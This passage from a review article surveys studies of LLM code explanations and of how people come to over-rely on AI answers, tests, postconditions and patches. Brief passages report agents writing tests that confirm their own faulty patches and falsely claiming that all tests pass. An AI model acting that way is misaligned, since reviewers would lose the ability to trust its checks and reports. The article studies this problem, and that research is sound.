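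The high precision also depends on how many of the explanations were incorrect. In the same batch, MetaReJ wrongly flags about 4 of the 31 correct explanations, or 12%. If a better tool got only 10 explanations in 100 wrong, and MetaReJ's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, MetaReJ would flag about 6 incorrect explanations and 11 correct ones, so most of its flags would be mistakes.

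### A replication with current models

Farrag (2026) reports much better figures in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a replication of an earlier study by Jin and Chen. In November 2026, six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs, some correct and others with a planted defect, and judged whether each one met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and another also asked for an explanation and a fix.

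When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted defect, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. For example, Claude Haiku rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the call for 35 and 21 to a call for 14 and 21, then showed that the next call was also for 14 and 21, which a developer can check by hand.

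Farrag found that asking for an explanation and a fix also made the models reject more correct programs. The false rejection rate was 5.4 percentage points higher than with a verdict alone, compared with an average increase of 18.8 points in Jin and Chen's results. Mislabeled programs accounted for part of the increase. Jin and Chen's published code never ran the checks in one large set of tests, so some defective programs counted as correct, and a model that spotted a real defect in one of them appeared to have raised a false alarm. Farrag audited the labels before calculating the 5.4 points, but later found defects in 79 more programs that had passed the audit. After further corrections, the false rejection rate was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and a fix, a difference of 2.2 points.

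One study found that 69.3% of explanations were incorrect, and another found that 99.5% identified the defect. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things.

| | Nguyen Tung and colleagues | Farrag |
|---|---|---|
| Models | CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o | Six models in use in November 2026 |
| Task | Repair a bug and explain the repair | Find a planted defect in a short program |
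| Explanations counted | All 1,756 in the set | Only those that came with a correct rejection |
| Judges | People | Two other models |
| Result | 30.7% correct | 99.5% identified the defect |

Counting only correct rejections makes a large difference, because a model that rejects a correct program has to describe a defect that doesn't exist. Suppose developers submit 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. At the corrected rates, the models would reject almost all of the buggy programs and about 5 of the 90 correct ones. The developers would read about 15 explanations of why a program is wrong, and about 10, or 65%, would point to a real defect. If half of the programs were buggy, the share would be about 94%. So even with these models, how far a developer can believe an explanation depends on how often the submitted code is wrong.

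Scores also depend on the difficulty of the task. In *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations* (2023), two graduate students judged 93% of explanations of introductory programs accurate, but only 82% complete. The explanations came from a 2023 model, so explanations of easy programs can score well without a newer model or a lenient AI judge. The agents in *ExplainBench* used newer models than the repair systems did, but they worked on large projects, and ITBear reports that they averaged only 0.38 on the intended behaviour of single functions.

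Model judges could still have inflated the 99.5%, and Farrag calls this part of the study exploratory. The judges saw the correct program, the buggy one and the lines that differed, so they mainly had to check whether the explanation pointed to the right place. In a trial, they accepted all 30 genuine explanations and rejected all 30 that Farrag had altered to point to a line without a defect. The trial did not test whether they would reject an explanation that located the defect correctly but said something false about it.

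Newer models probably account for some of the gap as well. To find out how much, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same bugs and have the same people judge all the explanations.

### When the explanation and the code disagree

Wrong explanations and wrong code are only loosely connected, so reviewers cannot reliably use one to detect the other. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5, on repairing 832 bugs from real Java projects and making checkable statements about each bug, such as which tests exposed it. The models named exactly the right tests for only 23.0% to 40.9% of the bugs, depending on the model. Their statements were accurate more often when the repair succeeded, but some patches passed all the tests even though the model had misdescribed how the program ran.

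Cai and colleagues also inspected 812 of the repairs by hand and found hallucinations in 72.7%. They count any patch that fails its tests or departs from what the developers intended as a hallucination, so this figure doesn't measure how many explanations were false. More relevant here, 45.9% of the hallucinations came from locating the bug in the wrong part of the code. An explanation of such a patch can describe the change accurately and still be wrong about the bug.

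Models can also write tests that support their own mistakes. Cai and colleagues warn that a new test may agree with the model's patch while both contradict the behaviour the developers wanted. If the shop's agent wrongly applied free shipping above 49 euros, it might also write a test that checks for free shipping at 49.50. The patch, the test and the explanation would all agree, and a reviewer might count them as three separate pieces of evidence even though they all came from the same error.

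*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) tests whether such beliefs cause bad patches or merely accompany them. It examines the claims agents make in their reasoning traces before submitting a patch. Most false claims were about how the existing code behaved or what the agent's changes would do. When the researchers corrected a key false claim in a single message, the agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases, typically by revising about 13 lines. This is good evidence that such beliefs cause bad patches, but a developer would first have to find the false claim to correct it. In a third of the failed patches, the researchers could not trace any defect to a false claim, so an agent can also write bad code without making one.

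False explanations can accompany useful repairs. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model received a record of the program's execution and a generated diagnosis. It repaired the code in two of six attempts, compared with none of six when it lacked the diagnosis, the record or both. The result is a reason not to treat a successful repair as proof that every statement in the diagnosis is true. The experiment had too few attempts to show how often a successful repair comes with a false statement in the diagnosis.

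### What the model sees before it explains

The material in a model's prompt affects how good its explanation is. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked three low-cost models to explain why a test failed. The prompts drew on eight kinds of material, including the code, the failing test, the error message and extracts of the lines most likely to matter. They tried 93 combinations: each kind alone, every pair, every set of three, and all eight together. The code and the failing test helped most, while very large prompts tended to produce vaguer explanations. A developer who wants to know why the shipping test fails should therefore give the model that test and the shipping code rather than the whole project.

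The researchers scored the explanations on six yes-or-no criteria, then gave them to a model that tried to fix the bug. Fixes succeeded more often with higher-scoring explanations, and those in the lowest-scoring quarter could lead to worse results than no explanation. Including a poor explanation in a pipeline handoff can therefore be worse than leaving it out.

The study's results call for caution because its roughly 10,000 explanations covered only 12 bugs, and a bug that is easy to explain may also be easy to fix. Some of the criteria are also superficial. One required only that an explanation refer to the code at least twice, whether or not the references supported its argument.

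Porbeck and colleagues also found a problem that may affect other benchmarks. When given no explanation, the models fixed 72% to 78% of the original Java bugs, but only 31% to 50% of the same bugs after the researchers translated them into Python. The researchers checked the two sets of fixes in different ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the drop is what one would expect if the models had seen the public bugs and their fixes during training. A model that has memorized a fix may also have memorized the reason for it, and would then explain well-known bugs better than new ones in a company's own code.

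### The missing reader

None of these benchmarks measures how an explanation affects the developer who reads it. *ExplainBench* comes closest, but it uses a model as the reader, and the model has to answer every question. A developer may skim the text, look at the code as well, or never think to ask what happens at 49.50. In the check with 40 questions, people mostly chose the same answers as the model, but that doesn't show whether they would have merged the patch.

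The scores also treat vague and misleading explanations as equally bad, though their effects may be quite different. A developer who learns too little from an explanation may open the code, while one who reads that the bug is "completely solved" may merge the patch immediately. A better score also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. If developers approved changes without reading the explanations, an audit could make every explanation more accurate without changing the over-reliance rate. Measuring that rate requires experiments in which people judge outputs with and without explanations.

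## Experiments on how people judge AI answers that come with explanations

Experimenters can measure the effect of an explanation by showing some people an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation, then comparing how often each group accepts it. Exam questions, trivia and puzzles suit this design because the experimenters know which answers are wrong and the participants do not need to know programming.

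### Answers that nobody can check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, assigned high-school graduates to five groups of 25. Palod and colleagues wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem, because someone who can work out the answer doesn't need the explanation. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants couldn't check the answers, and they earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a fixed three dollars.

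One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of text: the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation that another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers (over-reliance) | Difference in points |
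|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues found that one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Their figures do not support their other conclusions, that traces have the same effect and that only two-sided explanations improve people's judgement. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and summaries slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw traces and people who saw two-sided explanations both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw no explanation.

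Two-sided explanations have the lowest over-reliance rate, about 7 points below the rate for the group without explanations. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly three times in ten. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Two-sided explanations are worth testing in a larger trial, but this one doesn't establish that they work.

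The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is the same calculation as a defect rate for accepted code. The group without explanations had the highest rate, at 47.3%, while the other four groups ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%. The paper's own numbers therefore contradict the claim that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust.

Participants said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces, even though the model wrote the trace on its way to the answer and a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because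 they had already accepted the answer.

How much a two-sided explanation helps probably depends on the quality of its objections. In one published example, the AI has solved an integral correctly, and one objection is that a wrong sign in one step would have led to option B instead of A. A reader who knows some calculus could check that step. Other objections in the same explanation are vague, such as that the AI might have misapplied a symmetry rule.

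### Sources, contradictions and tone

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant named Theta answered half of them correctly. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both, and every participant saw every combination. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

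| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average over right and wrong answers. With no explanation or sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants got right. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Sources also raised agreement with right answers but lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

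Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation and no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so how convincing an explanation seemed gave almost no information about whether the answer was right. Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. They wrote one for 65.3% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but for only 27.6% of those with an explanation.

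The effect of the sources is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Part of that difference may be because careful people are more likely both to open a link and to question an answer. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't guaranteed with a tool in real use.

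People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, as three of the twelve did. For the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations were contradictory, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

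More persuasive explanations don't seem to make people's decisions less accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. They saw the facts of each case and GPT-4o's prediction, with either no explanation or one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it.

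Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation. People with explanations followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which may have kept them cautious. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

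### A striking difference that weakened on revision

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared explanations with other kinds of help. They measured accuracy and recovery, which is how often a person rejects the AI's wrong answer and then finds the right one.

In one experiment, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, each tried ten visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel of a pattern. One group worked alone, and the other four saw AI answers, six right and four wrong. When the AI answer was wrong, people who also saw a written explanation still chose the right panel in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%). People who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option did so in 30 of 80 (37.5%).

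The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported a significant difference in recovery. It argued from this and related results that there is a general "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant without improving their decisions. But it gave the same test result for recovery as for accuracy. In the revised version, the differences in recovery across the four groups with AI help are not significant (p = 0.055, just above the usual limit of 0.05). Cohen and colleagues dropped the general claim about persuasion and now conclude that no single kind of help works best for every task.

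A larger experiment might well confirm the difference, since a p-value of 0.055 doesn't show that it is zero. But a larger experiment with the same design would still have people in the two groups rejecting mistakes by different systems. The answers with explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the answers with probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. One system's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

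Recovery measures skill as well as doubt. People working alone solved only 24.6% of these puzzles, so a participant who rightly distrusted the AI often had little chance of finding the correct panel among eight. The recovery rate was 16.2%, but people may have rejected some of the other 83.8% of wrong answers without finding the right one.

A smaller experiment with similar puzzles separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. Its 27 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most to the model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy from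 the explanations.

Explanations did much better in a third experiment, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
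| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group that saw the model's explanations beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. The difference in accuracy is large and significant. The recovery result is less certain because the revised paper reports identical test results for recovery and accuracy here, as the first version did for the puzzles.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the contrast in the first version of their paper. People have to turn a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes before they can use it, while they can compare an explanation of a verbal argument with the argument line by line. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify, since everything needed to check a logic question is on the page. The probabilities helped less because the model often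 gave its answer a probability close to 100%, whether or not the answer was right.

### The layouts people like

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The model's final answers were all correct, but the researchers planted a single error in some of the reasoning. Participants had to say which step was wrong, if any, and later chose their favourite layout.

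| Layout | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

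People raised more than twice as many false alarms (seeing errors that weren't there) with their favourite layout, a plan followed by its solution, as with plain step-by-step text. This shows a gap between what people prefer and what helps them perform. It isn't evidence of over-trust, because people who raise false alarms trust correct reasoning too little.

The gap is also small in absolute terms. Each participant judged each layout for errors only once, so 19.2% must be 5 false alarms in 26, and 7.7% is probably 2 in 26. Plans were preferred by 13 votes to 11. The difference in finding planted errors is much larger and matters more for over-reliance, because a reader who misses the faulty step may accept the reasoning, but it is based on only six faulty examples of each of these two layouts.

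More participants picked the layout with smaller problems than any other as the best for critical evaluation. They were partly right, since it was second best for finding real errors, though it also produced the most false alarms.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes closer to measuring over-trust. Participants read chains of reasoning with planted errors, and those who agreed with a chain and trusted it more tended to detect fewer of its errors. This is a correlation, so trust may have made people less watchful, or missing an error may have left them with no reason for distrust. Detection was low when the error was a missing step, possibly because readers filled the gap themselves. A developer reading an explanation that never mentions orders between 49 and 50 euros could fill the gap in the same way.

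### What carries over to developers

The acceptance rates themselves don't apply to developers, because Palod and colleagues deliberately made it impossible for the exam participants to check the answers, whatever the reward. A developer can test a one-line change with an order of 49.50 in a couple of minutes. But a developer with a 400-line change and a deadline in an hour is closer to the participants' situation.

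Being able to check isn't enough either, since most people never opened any of Theta's sources, which took a click. Their pay didn't depend on how many questions they got right, so they had little reason to check. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and think aloud, participants opened sources in 63.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. A developer whose colleagues will ask about a change may likewise check more than one working alone, though neither study tested that.

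People who check an AI's answer may not start with its explanation. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looked for errors in reasoning traces and complained that the traces were long and repetitive. Some searched the web or compared a step with what they already knew. The equivalent for code is to run it or open the policy file, since both give evidence that doesn't come from the model.

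Whether people do better with explanations or sources also depends on the AI's accuracy. Theta was right half of the time, and people did better overall with sources alone than with explanations alone. If they responded in the same way to a tool that was right 90% of the time, explanations alone would give 72.1% correct decisions and sources alone 69.2%. Explanations alone would start to do better once the tool was right about 75% of the time. But people with explanations alone would still accept 82.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 68.2% for people with sources alone. People would probably also become less suspicious of a tool that was usually right, which would raise both rates.

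The law-test result is the most encouraging one for code, because readers can also compare code with an explanation line by line. This works best for a short function with its requirement beside it. In a large project, the information needed to spot an error may be in a file that neither the change nor the explanation mentions.

Expertise may also change the effect of explanations. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and 56.7% with a two-sided one. Those who said they knew the answer immediately scored 80.0% without an explanation and 61.5% with a two-sided one. The second comparison probably rests on very few judgements, since the researchers had chosen people who were unlikely to know the answers. Still, arguments against a correct answer may help newcomers but cause people who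 were already right to doubt themselves. Both effects could apply to the same developer, since most developers know some parts of their code well and are new to others.

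## Experiments in which developers judged generated code, tests and requirements

People who judged exam answers and trivia mostly had no way to check them. Developers can read and run code, so a plausible explanation might sway them less. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports how well 86 Python programmers judged correct and incorrect assertions, with and without an explanation.

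### An assertion that looks right

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result, for example that a shipping charge is never negative. Some researchers want models to turn a function's description into postconditions, so that developers can review those few lines instead of the whole function. This helps only if developers can tell correct postconditions from incorrect ones.

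Kaufman and Murali give the example of `has_close_elements`, a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It should return True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. A model's postcondition for it was in essence this, where `ret` is the function's result:

```
assert not ret or any(abs(a - b) < threshold
                      for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
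```

The postcondition passes if the function returned False, or if the list contains two different values that are closer than the threshold. This sounds like the description, but it rejects some correct answers because it skips every pair of equal values, when it should skip only the comparison of a number with itself. For example, if the list is 5 and 5 and the threshold is 1, the numbers are zero apart and the function should return True, but the postcondition skips the pair and reports an error. It also checks nothing when the function returns False, so a function that always returned False would pass.

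A developer who trusts this postcondition may break a correct function by changing it to ignore duplicates. Only 17.6% of the participants who judged the postcondition (probably 3 of 17) recognised that it was wrong. Of those who judged the correct postcondition for the same function, 76.9% accepted it.

The full experiment used 26 short functions from HumanEval, a public set of Python exercises. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition. Participants saw a function, its written description and a postcondition, and judged whether the postcondition was correct, assuming the function was correct. They also rated their confidence and how fully the postcondition captured what the function does. Each person received ten postconditions, half of them incorrect. About two thirds of the participants were professional developers.

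A postcondition counted as wrong if it would report an error on at least one correct result, so one that counted as right could still miss mistakes. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists have in common. A postcondition that counted as right for this function checks that every returned element is in both lists, that the result is in order, and that nothing appears twice. A function that always returned an empty list would pass all three checks.

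Each postcondition appeared either without a comment or with one of four kinds of comment. The comments for the function that compares two lists differed as follows.

| Comment | What it tells the reader about the right postcondition |
|---|---|
| Exact | All three checks |
| Over-specified | All three, plus a check that isn't there: that each element occurs only once in each list |
| Under-specified | Leaves out the check for duplicates |
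| Incorrect | Leaves out checks and adds one, that the result contains every shared element |

A comment that describes a postcondition exactly is a correct explanation even if the postcondition is wrong. For the faulty check above, such a comment might read, "If the result is True, two different values in the list are closer than the threshold." The reader still has to notice that the function's description doesn't require the values to differ.

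### How many wrong assertions got through

Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct postconditions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They did better than guessing, since they rejected incorrect postconditions almost twice as often as correct ones (49.0% against 26.1%). Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 for correct and incorrect postconditions alike, whether they accepted or rejected them, so a team could learn almost nothing from a reviewer's confidence about which approvals to check again.

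Suppose that a tool writes 100 postconditions, 20 of them wrong, and that developers judge them at these rates.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition is right | 59.1 | 20.9 | 80 |
| Postcondition is wrong | 10.2 | 9.8 | 20 |

The developers accept 69.3 postconditions, of which 10.2 are wrong. Their review lowers the share of wrong postconditions only from 20% to about 15%, and they reject a quarter of the correct ones. The over-reliance rate is 51% and the under-reliance rate is 26%.

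A second reviewer would be of limited help. If two people judged each postcondition independently and both had to approve it, about 11% of the accepted postconditions would still be wrong, and only 44 of the 80 correct ones would be accepted. Even this is optimistic, because reviewers' errors aren't independent. For the function that compares two lists, only 10% of participants spotted the wrong postcondition, so a second reviewer would usually miss it too.

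If the tool were more accurate and developers stayed as suspicious, they would reject more correct postconditions for every wrong one they caught. They would reject about ten if 5 postconditions in 100 were wrong, compared with two when 20 are wrong.

Participants also rejected correct postconditions. For a function called `match_parens`, 82.4% recognised that the wrong postcondition was wrong, but only 18.2% accepted the right one. So the averages don't come from a uniform habit of saying yes, and people can misjudge a postcondition in either direction depending on how it looks.

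Kaufman and Murali looked for other causes of the difference in accuracy. The wrong postconditions had slightly more branching logic, but this did not explain it. Programming experience, Python skill, practice with assertions and use of language models also did not predict how well participants did. On the wrong postconditions, participants who caught the error took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97. Reading more slowly may have helped them find the error, or suspecting an error may have made them spend longer.

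Participants were somewhat better at judging how complete a postcondition was. They rated correct postconditions as more complete than incorrect ones, and among the correct ones, their ratings rose with the number of planted bugs each could detect. The correlation between ratings and bugs detected was only 0.18, too weak to guide a decision about a single postcondition.

### What the comments changed

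Kaufman and Murali preregistered the prediction that comments would help people judge postconditions, depending on the comments' quality. They found no significant benefit from comments, even exact ones. After statistical adjustment, participants spent 94 seconds on a postcondition without a comment and 105 to 115 seconds on one with a comment.

Accuracy dropped significantly only with under-specified comments. The odds of a correct verdict were 42% lower with them than with exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). Accuracy with under-specified comments was 54.3%, so the odds ratio implies roughly 67% with exact ones. Participants were also more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005).

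Leaving something out did more harm than stating something false, possibly because an omission can hide the mistake in a wrong postcondition. In this experiment, a wrong postcondition is too strict somewhere, and an under-specified comment drops one of its conditions. If the comment drops the faulty condition, it describes what the postcondition should have checked. For `has_close_elements`, such a comment might read, "If the result is True, two numbers in the list are closer than the threshold," which matches the function's description. But this can't be the full explanation, because it would harm verdicts mainly on wrong postconditions, and the effects of comments did not differ between right and wrong postconditions.

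The evidence for harm is also fairly thin. Accuracy was 62.7% without any comment, 8.4 points higher than with under-specified comments, but that comparison is only descriptive. Each figure is based on roughly 140 judgements, so chance could easily produce the gap. Kaufman and Murali did not correct for multiple tests, on the grounds that their main analyses used only a few statistical models. A correction for the three comparisons between exact comments and the other kinds would typically have lowered the significance threshold to about 0.017, and the drop in accuracy would not have met it. The rise in confidence would have remained significant after a similar correction for four comparisons.

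Two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generated the postconditions for an earlier study, and GPT-3.5 wrote the missing comments. Kaufman and Murali expect the results to hold for newer models because they studied people's understanding rather than a model's ability. That is reasonable for the basic asymmetry, but newer models may make different mistakes, and subtler ones could be harder to spot. The functions were also short and self-contained, and participants worked in an online survey rather than a programming environment. A developer at work could run the code on the list of two fives in less time than most participants spent reading.

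### Why people missed the errors

To see how programmers reach a verdict, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more people to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, people read the English text first and then looked for it in the code, often comparing the two clause by clause. This worked well for `any_int`, where one participant noticed that the wrong postcondition was "missing the requirement that they are all integers". It works less well on the faulty check for `has_close_elements`, because the code matches every clause of the description but also contains an extra condition, which is the mistake.

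The most direct way to show that a postcondition is wrong is to build an example on which it fails. People did this in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged a postcondition wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. People may therefore never build such an example for a wrong postcondition that looks right.

Participants were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition, compared with 4 of the other 38. One participant said they might have missed "some subtle detail" but that the postcondition sounded correct. Intuition may not have caused these errors, since people probably fall back on it when a case is hard. Every postcondition in this part came with an exact comment, so the interviews can't show what effect the comments had.

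Beginners make a related mistake when they read whole functions. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had finished one programming course. They gave the students a task description and a function that Code Llama, an older model, had written for it. The students first predicted what a correct function would return for three inputs, then what this function would return. Half of the functions contained bugs, and the researchers warned students in the instructions that the code might not match the description.

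The students got all three predictions about the code right in 32.5% of the tasks, and did worse when the code was wrong. At least once, 29 of the 32 predicted that the code would return the intended result when it returned something else. One wrong function reverses each word in a list, sorts the list, and then reverses the words again, which undoes the reversal the task asked for. A comment in the code says that the last step reverses the words again. Zi and colleagues found no significant effect of comments overall, but the versions with and without comments also differed in their code, so this is a weaker test than the one with postconditions.

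A reviewer trying to predict what code will do can instead predict what it was supposed to do, so the prediction exposes a bug only if the reviewer then runs the code.

### Choosing between working patches

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, studied larger pieces of code. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and analysed 93 responses after excluding people who withheld consent or failed attention checks. Participants compared a patch by GPT-4o with one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each of four real security flaws in Java projects. One flaw, for example, let a specially crafted image file make a program loop forever.

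Both patches worked in every case. The researchers ran the tests, inspected the patches by hand, and told participants that both had passed. A participant could therefore prefer the clumsier patch but couldn't accept a wrong one, so the study did not measure over-reliance. Participants also did not see a separate rationale for either patch. They saw a description of the flaw, the original code and the two diffs, each with between 4 and 11 added comments.

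People were more likely to choose a patch when they felt they understood how it removed the flaw, and each extra point of understanding on a five-point scale multiplied the odds by 2.5. An extra point for believing that the patch kept the program's other behaviour intact multiplied the odds by 2.6, and an extra point for believing that it removed the flaw multiplied them by 2.1. When Iannone and colleagues asked directly, 82% of participants said that the added comments had influenced them. But when participants explained each choice in their own words, they mentioned comments in only 8% of their answers. Comments may influence people's choices without people thinking of them as a reason, or the direct question may have prompted agreement. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because nobody saw the same patch with and without its comments.

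The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for the students, and talked more about readable code and good practice. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took the patches' correctness for granted because they knew that the tests had passed. That assumption was safe in this experiment, but an agent's claim that "All tests pass" may be false. If reviewers respond to it in the same way, they will look least closely at correctness, the property that matters most.

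After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one patch and a model the other, then let them choose again. Participants abandoned their choice in 17.2% of cases when told that a model had written it, and in 6.5% when told that a human had. The students accounted for the whole difference, but 14 professionals are too few to show that experience protects against this effect. Participants changed their minds without any change in the code, so a stated preference for human work doesn't mean that people catch a model's errors.

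### Readers who never see the code

Some people who use generated code can't read it and must rely on the explanation alone. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested ten marketing and sales professionals on eight analyses of a television company's sales data. Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, wrote and ran the code, then explained its methods and results. The researchers hid the code and corrected the explanations by hand where necessary to make them accurate and complete, so false explanations couldn't account for anything participants missed.

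Participants had good reason to be suspicious of the AI, but they still missed serious flaws. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the instructions asked participants to identify shortcomings. The three best performers would earn a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base payment. Each person also had to restate the AI's method before criticising it. Most flaws on the list compiled from the researchers' and participants' findings were found by only a few participants, often just one. No participant found some of the flaws that could lead to a bad business decision.

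Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most of the participants, who were marketing professionals, missed this. They noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Similarly, Skitka's training reduced only the errors people made by following a wrong instruction. One chief marketing officer objected to the lack of evidence: "we're just supposed to trust the results".

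In a follow-up with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. For half of each person's tasks, they also listed two alternatives for each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the pricing flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. With groups this small, chance could explain either pattern. The study had no group without explanations, because someone who can't read code would have had almost nothing to judge.

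### Understanding code that a model wrote for you

Developers who generate code also learn less about it than if they had written it, which makes later errors harder to find. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java method themselves, generate another with the chat model Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in the two methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and without warning asked participants to find them.

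| | Own code | Generated with the chat model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time on the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average seconds per error found | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Found errors that people put down to remembering the code | 59.3% | 34.3% | n/a |

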